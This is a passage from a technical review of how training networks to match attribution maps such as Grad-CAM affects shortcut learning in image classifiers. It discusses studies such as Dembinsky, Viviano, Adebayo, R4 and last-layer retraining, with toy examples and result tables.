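CAM alignment is Yang and colleagues' own method, and its success with colour is harder to explain. The method trains the network's class activation map to match a map from a vision-language model. For the coloured digits, they reduced the target to a thin band along the digit's edge and trained the network on the map loss alone for the first 11 of 30 epochs. The pixels in the band are coloured too, so the network could still base its decision on colour even if its map stayed within the band. Perhaps matching the band makes the network develop features that respond to edges, which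 it then uses to recognise shapes. A run with the whole digit as the target would help test this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

### More plausible maps without a matching change in behaviour

The objectives rank differently when they are compared on plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it mainly with Importance Mass, the share of a map's total absolute attribution that lies on the object. Invariance and Alignment improved Importance Mass most, with average gains of up to 14 points. Sufficiency had a modest effect, and Uncertainty had no consistent effect.

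They computed the maps with six attribution methods. Saliency (the method used in training), SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients use input gradients. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. The gradient maps improved most, and the others improved less consistently.

If a network had stopped using the background, covering the background should affect its predictions less, and Occlusion maps should also shift to the object. Their smaller shift suggests that training changed the gradients more than it changed the decisions. Occlusion also has limits, because ordinary training images don't contain covered squares.

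The plausibility gains also did not vary with the type or strength of the shortcut, unlike the gains in robustness and reliance. Dembinsky and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure (here, agreement with the mask) tends to become less useful once people optimise it directly.

### Why fidelity can fall when the other measures improve

To measure fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues used the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), which removes an image's parts step by step and checks whether the network still gives its original answer. One sequence starts with the parts that have the highest attribution, and the other starts with those that have the lowest. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the answer survives step $i$ of the highest-first sequence and 0 otherwise, and let $L_i$ be the same for the lowest-first sequence. Then, for $n$ steps,

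$$\mathrm{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

The score is high if removing the highest-scoring parts changes the answer early and removing the lowest-scoring parts does not. The weight $w_i$ is largest for the early steps. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02.

In one case, the ResNet-18 with a patch that matched the class 95% of the time, VisFIS* raised accuracy on the shifted test set and foreground-only accuracy, lowered shortcut-only accuracy, and moved the maps towards the item. Only DDS got worse, falling across the attribution methods.

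Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance changed the maps more than the network's behaviour. Before guidance, the maps highlighted the patch, which was faithful because the network depended on it. Afterwards, they highlighted the item, although the network was still partly sensitive to the patch.

A small example supports this explanation but also suggests another. Suppose an image has four parts: the patch, the item and two empty areas. The empty areas always have the lowest attribution.

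| The answer survives as long as the image contains | Highest attribution | $M$ | $L$ | DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patch | patch, then item | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.55 |
| the patch | item, then patch | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.42 |
| the patch or the item | item, then patch | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.55 |

The top row shows the network before guidance. In the middle row, the map has moved to the item but the decision still does not rely on it, so the score falls. In the bottom row, the network has learned to recognise the item and can give the same answer from either cue. This is better behaviour, but no map could score above 0.55 for this network. The score still falls by about a point because both cues must now be removed to change the answer.

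A drop in DDS can therefore mean that the map has become less faithful, or that the network has gained a second sufficient cue. Comparing each map with the best possible order of removal would help separate these cases.

The second explanation fits Sufficiency well. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved robustness and foreground preference, but DDS fell for all six attribution methods. Sufficiency does not constrain the maps, so there is no obvious reason for them to change ahead of the behaviour. It trains the network to classify from the item alone, while the ordinary loss still rewards using the background.

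Invariance and Alignment raised DDS for some gradient-based maps, but less consistently than they raised plausibility. Guidance raised DDS more often for the vision transformer, partly because many of its scores started lower. A high DDS would not show that a network uses the intended feature, as the top row of the table illustrates.

### How far the results extend

Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each objective in the main results by its accuracy on the shifted test set, although an appendix describes tuning on the validation set. Choosing the best of five values on the test data inflates the gains. If each value's average accuracy varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five settings with no real effect would appear about 1.2 points better than it was. Some of the 1.6-point gain from constraining attributions could therefore come from this choice.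 The bias also strengthens the negative finding, because these objectives did poorly even though the selection favoured them.

The constraints may also have been too weak. The largest value of $\lambda$ was 1, and the Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, especially for the vision transformer. Yang and colleagues used a weight of 160 for the coloured digits, though for a different loss. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that small weights already changed the maps and that larger ones added little. This result makes it less likely that stronger guidance would have changed the maps much more, but it does not directly test whether stronger guidance would have changed the decisions.

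The images are synthetic, and the masks are far more precise than most real annotations. Natural images may contain several spurious features, some of which overlap the object.

The results apply to Grad-CAM only by analogy, because the training signal was the input gradient and none of the six evaluation methods was Grad-CAM. Input gradients score individual pixels, whereas Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid, so a Grad-CAM loss could change a network differently. The same four objectives would work with Grad-CAM. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) covers existing methods of this kind.

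Dembinsky and colleagues do not reject attribution constraints altogether. They cite work on metal fatigue in which the target has a physical basis. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) trains a network to locate the tip of a crack from measurements of surface deformation. Grad-CAM had shown that two networks with similar predictions used different regions. For one, it mostly highlighted the path of the crack, and for the other, the area ahead of the tip, where theory predicts a characteristic stress field. The target for the new network's attributions is that stress field, calculated for the load in question, so unlike an object outline, it comes from a theory of what produces the measurements.

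### Earlier evidence from X-rays

An earlier study had already found a weak link between better maps and better predictions, using medical images. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected networks that generalise well to have maps that agree with expert masks. They trained a ResNet-18 with five methods that use such masks:

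- "Masked" trains on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled.
- ActDiff penalises the distance between the representations of the original image and its masked version.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those representations apart, while the main network learns to prevent it.
- GradMask and RRR penalise input gradients outside the mask.

As expected, across training runs on simple synthetic images, networks with better maps also classified better. The task was to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. The position of a small box indicated the correct answer in training but the wrong one at test time.

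The X-rays gave a different result. In one task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training images with this condition came from just one of the two sources. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images showed the chest from the same direction. The test sets reversed both correlations. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The overlap is the IoU between the mask and the pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients attributions.

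| Method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the heart images, ActDiff improved the overlap most, but the Masked method had the highest average AUC. On the pneumonia images, ActDiff had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. GradMask tied for the best overlap there but did no better than guessing. Across all the X-ray runs, Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between better maps and better generalisation.

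A mask cannot remove a spurious feature inside it. The circular mask used for the heart images excluded only the edges, so differences in brightness or contrast between the two sources would extend into the circle, much as a colour cast extends over the clothes.

ActDiff's result on pneumonia is weaker evidence about guidance than it seems. In a wider search for settings, ActDiff reached an AUC of 0.71 with a penalty weight of about 10⁻¹². Viviano and colleagues suspect that the small masks make even tiny weights effective, but a term that small should barely affect an ordinary training step. The chosen learning rate was also nearly 600 times lower than the baseline's, so slower training may explain much of the gain. The result still shows that a network can generalise better while its maps get worse.

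The study also shows how much the results depend on using shifted data to choose the settings. In a further experiment, the validation set had the same correlation as the training set, and the penalty weights stayed at 1. Validation scores were mostly high, but test scores were poor. On the pneumonia images, no method reached an AUC of 0.5. The gains in both studies relied on tuning with shifted data, which users may not have in practice.

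The samples were small and the changes in correlation large, and Viviano and colleagues caution against concluding that maps and generalisation are never related.

### VisFIS and the role of faithful maps

Ying and colleagues had more success with the same four objectives. Their networks answered questions about images, which were input as lists of detected objects, each represented by a set of numbers. Annotations marked which objects were relevant to each question. The shifted test sets changed the mix of question types, so the usual answers to certain wordings became less reliable.

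On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, the combined method raised accuracy on shifted data from 36.8% to 43.8%. Some of that gain does not require annotations, since training on random subsets of the objects reached 39.1%. On two sets of natural photographs, the gains were about 3 and 2.5 percentage points.

Earlier work on such networks had found that random annotations helped as much as real ones, which suggested that guidance was only a form of general regularisation. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated their training with random annotations. Accuracy on shifted CLEVR-XAI data fell to 33.3%, lower than with ordinary training, so their gain depends on marking the right objects.

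The objectives rank differently on CLEVR-XAI than on cFMNIST. When each was used alone, Alignment raised shifted accuracy by 4.8 points, Sufficiency by 4.1, Invariance by 2.1 and Uncertainty by 1.5. Combining them raised it by 7.0 points, well below the 12.5-point sum of the separate gains, so their effects partly overlap.

Alignment may have done so well there because of the type of shortcut. The unreliable cue was the wording of the question, so pushing the network to use the relevant object could make it rely less on wording, whereas on cFMNIST both cues are in the image. The question-answering network also received each object as a separate input, which makes it easier to direct attribution to one object than when the input is pixels.

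Ying and colleagues then examined about four million individual predictions. When a map was faithful, its plausibility was closely related to the network's accuracy, which was about 90% for fully plausible maps and about 12.5% for minimally plausible ones. When a map was unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

This supports the idea that a plausible map is informative only if it is faithful. As Ying and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that making faithful maps more plausible improves predictions. Difficult questions could lead to both poor maps and wrong answers. Their best network also had less plausible maps than the baseline, with an average rank correlation with the human annotations of 0.23 after combined training, compared with 0.29 after ordinary training. Better agreement with the annotations therefore cannot by itself explain the higher accuracy.

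They also asked whether tests of reasoning on familiar data predict accuracy on shifted data. The tests measured whether a network answers correctly from the relevant objects alone, becomes uncertain without them, and ignores changes to everything else. Across many networks, accuracy on familiar data correlated with accuracy on shifted data at 0.863. Adding the three tests to the prediction lowered the correlation to 0.852. Networks that passed the tests were therefore no more likely to handle shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data suggested.

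## How a correct-looking heat map can hide a shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues found that guidance improved heat maps more consistently than it changed decisions. This may be partly because the activation of a cell in a Grad-CAM map can depend on pixels far outside the square it covers. The cell over the bird can therefore hold information about the water.

### How background information reaches the bird's cell

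In a network with 3-by-3 filters, a first-layer unit receives input from 3 by 3 pixels. A second-layer unit receives input from 3 by 3 first-layer units, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels. The region of the image that feeds into a unit is called its receptive field. It grows with each layer, and it grows faster after each pooling layer because pooling shrinks the grid. In VGG16, a widely used network that takes 224-by-224 images, each cell in the last convolutional layer lies over 16 by 16 pixels but has a receptive field of 196 by 196.

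Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show the consequences in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a variant of VGG16 on ImageNet after cutting the connections from the lowest nine of its 14 rows of cells to the final layers. The other five rows lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, but they also receive input from the next 90, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels could not affect the answer. The network classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut.

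The receptive field is only an upper limit, and training determines how much of it a unit uses. *FAME* (2026) compares face-recognition networks of different depths. In the shallowest, each cell drew mostly on a fixed local area, but in two deeper ones, cells at the top of the grid collected information from the centre of the face.

A small example shows how this can mislead. Let the bird cue $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the water cue $w$ be +1 for water and −1 for land. The last layer has one feature map with two cells. The background's cell is always 0, and the bird's cell has the activation $a=b+3w+5$. The head averages the two cells and subtracts 2.5, so the score for "waterbird" is

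$$s=\tfrac12 a-2.5=0.5\,b+1.5\,w$$

and a positive score means "waterbird".

| Image | Activation at the bird | Heat on the bird | Heat on the background | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 2 | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | waterbird |
| Landbird on land | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | landbird |

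The answer follows the background in every row, although all the heat for "waterbird" is on the bird. The amount of heat depends on the background, but rescaling each map so that its hottest cell is 1 makes the four maps identical.

The map even passes the fidelity test from the first toy network. Setting the bird's cell to zero lowers the score for a waterbird on water from 2 to −2.5, a drop of 4.5, which is exactly the value the map assigns to that cell. The map correctly identifies which cell matters, but the cell's position does not show which pixels determined its activation.

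An explanation loss that penalises heat outside the bird's mask is already zero for this network, so it cannot correct the shortcut. It can even help create such a shortcut, because a network that starts with its water signal in the background's cell can lower the loss by moving the signal to the bird's cell, without relying on it any less. The penalty in eX2L has the same weakness, because the label network's map would not overlap with a confounder map that covers only the water.

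### Heat on cells that the network does not use

Taimeskhanov and colleagues were mainly interested in a different error. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, even if the later layers use some of its cells and ignore others. Suppose a feature map is 4 at the bird and 1 at the water, and the later layers multiply the water's cell by 2 and ignore the bird's. The gradient is 0 at the bird and 2 at the water, so the map's weight is their average, 1, and the heat map is identical to the feature map. The bird gets 80% of the heat, even though its cell doesn't affect the score.

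To measure this error, they made 100 images, each combining two photographs of the same kind of animal, with one photograph in the part their network could not see. They calculated the heat map's strength as the square root of its summed squared values, then divided the strength in the unseen part by the strength over the whole image. For Grad-CAM, the ratio averaged 22.7% on these images and 21.6% on a second set of 100 generated images. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, scored 0% on both sets.

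However, HiResCAM would not expose the shortcut in the bird-and-water network. Both gradients there are 0.5, so HiResCAM would produce the same map as Grad-CAM. The two errors also affect different networks. A ResNet averages its last feature maps before the head, which makes the gradients equal across cells and prevents the error that HiResCAM corrects. However, its cells can still carry information from elsewhere in the image.

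### Cues that share the same pixels

Hair colour and lighting affect the same pixels, whereas the two cues in the bird-and-water network start out in different ones. Suppose a network has to recognise blond hair, and most of the training photographs of blond people are brightly lit while most of the others are dim. Blond colour and strong light both make hair look brighter. Say blond colour adds 1 to the hair's brightness and strong light adds 2.

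| Photograph | Brightness of the hair | Brightness of the wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, strong light | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Blond, weak light | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark, strong light | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dark, weak light | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a network answers "blond" whenever the hair is brighter than 1.5, its answers track the strength of the light, and it gets the second and third photographs wrong, even though all its evidence comes from the hair. A network can get all four right by subtracting the wall's brightness, which indicates the strength of the light, from the hair's. This puts some of the attribution on the wall, so penalizing attribution outside the hair would favour the shortcut over the correct rule.

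As with the coloured digits and the tinted clothes, a spatial penalty cannot distinguish the two cues. A more accurate mask or a finer map would not help. Dembinsky and colleagues included the tint to represent differences between imaging equipment or sites. Removing such a shortcut requires other information, such as labels for the lighting or copies of each photograph under different light.

### Planted signals in medical images

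In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal shortcuts to someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age categories, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. In each dataset, they added a spurious signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

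They confirmed each network's reliance on the signal without using explanations. They took images that the network did not assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and counted how often the answer changed to that class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

The study compared attribution maps, TCAV and influence functions as explanations. The attribution maps came from input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. The study did not test Grad-CAM, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

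Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of attribution maps with SSIM. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for input gradients. The ideal map highlights only the planted signal.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: spurious network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Tagged images: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
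| Blurred images: spurious network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Images without a tag: spurious and normal networks | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, and the stripes gave similar results. But the maps also highlighted the tag when a network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the normal network's maps were even closer to the ideal map than the spurious network's. Heat on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

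The blur was much harder to detect, but its exact effect is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix lists a similarity of 0.70, instead of 0.21, for what appears to be the same comparison on hands.

The last row represents a user who has only images without the signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such a user would not detect the shortcut from the maps. By their own scale, the two networks' maps are only weakly similar, so the maps did differ. But a user usually has no normal network for comparison, and even with one could not tell from the difference that a tag was responsible. Comparing two normal networks would show how much such maps differ even without the shortcut.

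When the researchers tested for each shortcut specifically, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results for normal and spurious networks were too similar to reveal the shortcut. Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when the test image was tagged, so a user would again have to start with a tagged image to find the shortcut.

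Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but not others. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
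|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who saw TCAV results and had received a warning rejected the spurious network. Heat maps did make people more doubtful of it. Among those who had not been warned, SmoothGrad lowered the spurious network's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal network's at 4.

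Grad-CAM does well in an easier case. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images in which a white square in one corner indicates the class "automobile". Its accuracy was 98% with the square and 63% without. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the square in every marked image, and on the same corner in 92% of the clean ones. Even a user who had never seen the square could suspect a shortcut from the heat on an empty corner. This case is easier because the shortcut is visible, compact and separate from the object, unlike a blur or a change in lighting.

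Maps of clean images do not always give such a warning. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not highlight a patch that was missing from the image. The paper instead traced the error to an influential training image and located the patch there.

### What the sanity checks establish

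Grad-CAM's reputation for fidelity rests partly on two earlier tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer down, and checked whether the maps changed. They then trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A method whose maps don't change in these tests cannot explain what the network has learned.

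Grad-CAM and input gradients passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. However, in the random-weights test on ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM's maps had about as high an SSIM with the trained network's maps as the failed methods' maps did.

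Passing the randomization tests shows that a method's maps depend on the network's weights and training labels, but the highlighted pixels may not determine the network's answer. In the bird-and-water network, Grad-CAM would highlight the bird, and randomizing the weights in the earlier layers would generally change that map. Grad-CAM could therefore pass even though its map hides the shortcut.

The later study also shows that finding a planted signal is not enough to make a method reliable. Guided Backpropagation had failed the sanity checks, yet its maps for spurious networks came closest to the ideal map of the tag, with similarities of 0.81 for hands, 0.76 for knees and 0.88 for dogs. For normal networks, the similarities were still 0.61, 0.63 and 0.81. The method tends to highlight sharp edges, such as those of a tag, whether or not the network uses them.

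Training can also make a method less reliable than it was when researchers tested it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work by Heo, Joo and Moon, who fine-tuned a network to make its Grad-CAM maps unreliable. Attribution-guided training has a different purpose, but it also optimises the maps directly, so a method that works well on ordinary networks may not work as well on networks trained this way.

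### Making the attribution robust

In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) accept that ordinary attribution maps are a poor training target, so they train the network to keep its attributions stable when the irrelevant pixels change. Their method, R4, extends the RRR loss, which penalises input gradients on pixels marked as irrelevant.

The weakness of RRR is that it checks the gradient only at the training images. In a post on the problem, Suraj Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, points out that two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients. For example, let $x$ be the value of an irrelevant pixel, and suppose it is a whole number in every training image. A network could compute

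$$f(x)=x-\frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi},\qquad f'(x)=1-\cos(2\pi x)$$

The gradient is 0 at every whole number, so the RRR penalty is also 0. Yet the score rises by 1 each time the pixel's value rises by 1. Between the training values, the gradient reveals this dependence, reaching 2 at the halfway points.

R4 therefore searches around each training image for the largest gradient:

$$\mathcal L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2$$

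The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, so the search changes only the irrelevant pixels, by a total distance of at most $\epsilon$. In the one-pixel example, searching within a distance of 0.5 finds the gradient of 2, but searching within 0.1 finds only 0.19, so the method depends on searching far enough.

Small gradients throughout this neighbourhood limit how much the output can change. Ghitu and colleagues derive a maximum change of $\delta\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$ when the gradient on the irrelevant pixels never exceeds $\delta$. Their proof assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivative, which is false in general. In the one-pixel example, the gradient never exceeds 2, but the second derivative reaches about 6.3. Their bound still holds, because a function whose slope is at most $\delta$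 cannot change by more than $\delta\epsilon$ over a distance of $\epsilon$.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 tries random changes to the irrelevant pixels, and Adv-R4 follows gradients to search for the worst change. Both can miss the maximum. Cert-R4 calculates a range that must contain every possible gradient in the neighbourhood, which guarantees an upper bound on the maximum but often overestimates it.

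As printed, the formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training image, whereas the main objective measures the gradient's size. These formulas would not penalise a network with a constant gradient of 10 on the background. The argument about the output therefore also requires the gradient at the training image to be small.

Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 consistently reduces misclassifications by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. This is a relative reduction, so an error rate of 30% would fall to 24%. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The first three datasets have artificial shortcuts: corner patches in the images and names added to the film reviews. The last column is calculated from the best version of R4.

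| Dataset | Best earlier method | Cert-R4 | Best version of R4 | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with patches | 88.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 56% |
| Skin images with patches | 70.8% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 68.6% | not tested | 83.0% | 46% |
| Skin photographs (ISIC) | 70.9% | 71.5% | 78.2% | 25% |
| Plant images | 76.0% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 26% |

The reductions all exceed 20% only if one picks the best version for each dataset. On the ISIC photographs, Cert-R4 gains 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.2, and Adv-R4 scores 66.7%, below the best earlier method. Average accuracy on that dataset rises from 86.2% to 87.3% at best, an 8% reduction in errors. Cert-R4 also has no results for the two largest networks, and its accuracy on the artificial image datasets fell quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

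R4 can address the shortcut in the bird-and-water network. It computes gradients with respect to the image's pixels, so the water cue's effect of 1.5 on the score shows up at the water, whichever cell carries the signal. Ordinary RRR does this too, but R4 also protects against gradients that are small only at the training images. Its guarantee covers only small changes, however, and replacing a lake with a forest changes many pixels by large amounts.

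R4 cannot separate hair colour from lighting. If the mask marks the hair as relevant, the network can use either cue there without a penalty. If it marks the hair as irrelevant, the penalty discourages using either cue there.

### Tests that would expose the shortcut

Changing the image shows what the bird-and-water network uses. Moving a waterbird from water to land lowers the score from 2 to −1 and changes the answer, while replacing the waterbird with a landbird on the same water lowers the score only to 1 and doesn't change the answer. Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of test to confirm their planted shortcuts. The equivalent test for lighting is to change the light in a photograph while keeping the person's hair colour fixed.

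A second test is to cover regions of the image. Suppose covering the bird sets $b$ to 0 and covering the water sets $w$ to 0. For a waterbird on water, covering the bird lowers the score from 2 to 1.5, while covering the water lowers it to 0.5. The water therefore matters three times as much as the bird. Covering pixels rather than cells of the feature map is important, because deleting the bird's cell would seem to confirm the misleading heat map.

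The content that replaces a covered region also matters, because plain masking can produce unnatural images, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*. Their method searches for regions whose removal pushes the network towards a competing class, and fills them with a mix of blurred, low-detail and average-coloured content. But removing regions cannot separate hair colour from lighting, because covering the hair removes both.

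The third test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the background from the network's representation. In the bird-and-water network, the activation at the bird is 7 or 9 on water and 1 or 3 on land, so a threshold of 5 identifies the background every time. No single threshold separates waterbirds from landbirds, because waterbirds produce 3 and 9 and landbirds produce 1 and 7. A probe can also find lighting information in the activations over the hair, but finding a signal does not prove that the network's answer depends on it.

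## What the final representation still contains

A representation can also contain information about the bird even when the network bases its prediction on the background. Replacing only the last layer may be enough to correct such a network. Other corrections change which positions or units reach that layer. None of the methods below uses a Grad-CAM map as a training target.

### Retraining only the last layer

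*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network with ERM and then freezes every layer except the last. The outside information comes from a small held-out set with groups of equal size. DFR computes these images' representations and fits a new last layer to them by logistic regression. This can work only if ERM has learned the intended features and a weighted sum of activations can separate them from the spurious ones.

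To test the first condition, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds, then evaluated them on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images with matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

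All three networks could recognise the birds about equally well, even the one trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. However, all three started from ImageNet weights, so much of this ability may have come from that earlier training.

A second experiment used networks without pretraining. Each image, called a domino, had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the spurious feature. The bottom half carried the intended feature: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the two halves always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. Logistic regression on the representation still recovered the intended feature with high accuracy for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images were exceptions, it did so for all three.

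*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) repeated DFR on Waterbirds and on ISIC skin photographs. In the ISIC photographs, coloured patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. DFR raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%, and on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But it lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, which made them the new group with the lowest accuracy.

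DFR gave zero weight to 65% of the units (individual numbers in the representation) on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC. On ISIC, some of the remaining units highlighted the lesion in images without a patch and the patch in images with one.

### The neuron spurious score

The same team later turned such observations into a measure. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, define the neuron spurious score of unit $i$ as

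$$s_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_p b_{ij}(p)\,m_j(p)}{\sum_p b_{ij}(p)}$$

The score for unit $i$ uses a Grad-CAM map computed for the unit, instead of for a class, on each image $j$. The value $b_{ij}(p)$ is 1 at positions $p$ where the heat exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the mask $m_j$ marks the spurious feature. Each image contributes the fraction of its above-threshold positions that lie inside the mask, so an image with seven out of ten inside contributes 0.7. The score is the average over 50 training images, and the formula is the same for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

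In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, the units' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Units above 0.7 consistently highlighted the patch, and units below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion. Units in between highlighted the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Le and colleagues call the representation "partially disentangled" because some units carry only one of the two features, but many carry both.

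Switching off the units above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. With a last layer retrained on balanced data, switching them off raised it from 51% to 56%. Most of the shortcut therefore did not depend on these units alone.

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had no clear set of patch units. Its average score was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, which Le and colleagues attribute to more spread-out maps. That could explain a low score for a small patch, but on Waterbirds the background fills most of the picture, so a spread-out map should score high. Units with empty maps count as 0 and may have lowered the average. The transformer's attention weights also showed that, in one layer, four of the twelve attention heads drew heavily on the coloured patch while encoding a part of the lesion, so the two features can mix long before the last layer.

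The score also shows that networks with similar accuracy can have very different representations. On ISIC, PruSC, an earlier method by the same team that removes connections throughout a trained network, reached about the same worst-group accuracy as DFR with very different units.

| ResNet-18 on ISIC | Worst-group accuracy | Average score of units in use |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 37% | 0.40 |
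| DFR | 71% | 0.39 |
| PruSC | 73% | 0.18 |

Le and colleagues conclude that two common assumptions are incomplete. The first, behind last-layer methods, is that the network has learned enough about the intended features. High overall accuracy can hide the fact that it hasn't. The second, behind pruning methods, is that the parts of a network that encode the shortcut do nothing else. To test the second assumption, the team searched the ResNet-18 for a subnetwork using training data without any patches. The patch hardly affected the subnetwork's accuracy within either class, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49% because the removed connections had also helped to recognise malignant lesions.

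The score has the same weaknesses as the Grad-CAM maps used to compute it. Le and colleagues show a unit that seems to follow the edge of the patch but scores low because its heat lies just outside the patch. A unit whose heat lies on the bird would score 0 even if its activation depended on the water.

### How pooling mixes features

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace much of the mixing to global average pooling, where a ResNet averages each feature map over all positions. For example, a network might have two feature maps, each with one position on the bird and one on the background. A waterbird produces an activation of 2 in each map. Water produces 6 in map 1 and 2 in map 2. Landbirds and land produce 0 in both.

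| Image | Map 1: bird, background | Map 2: bird, background | Average of map 1 | Average of map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2, 6 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
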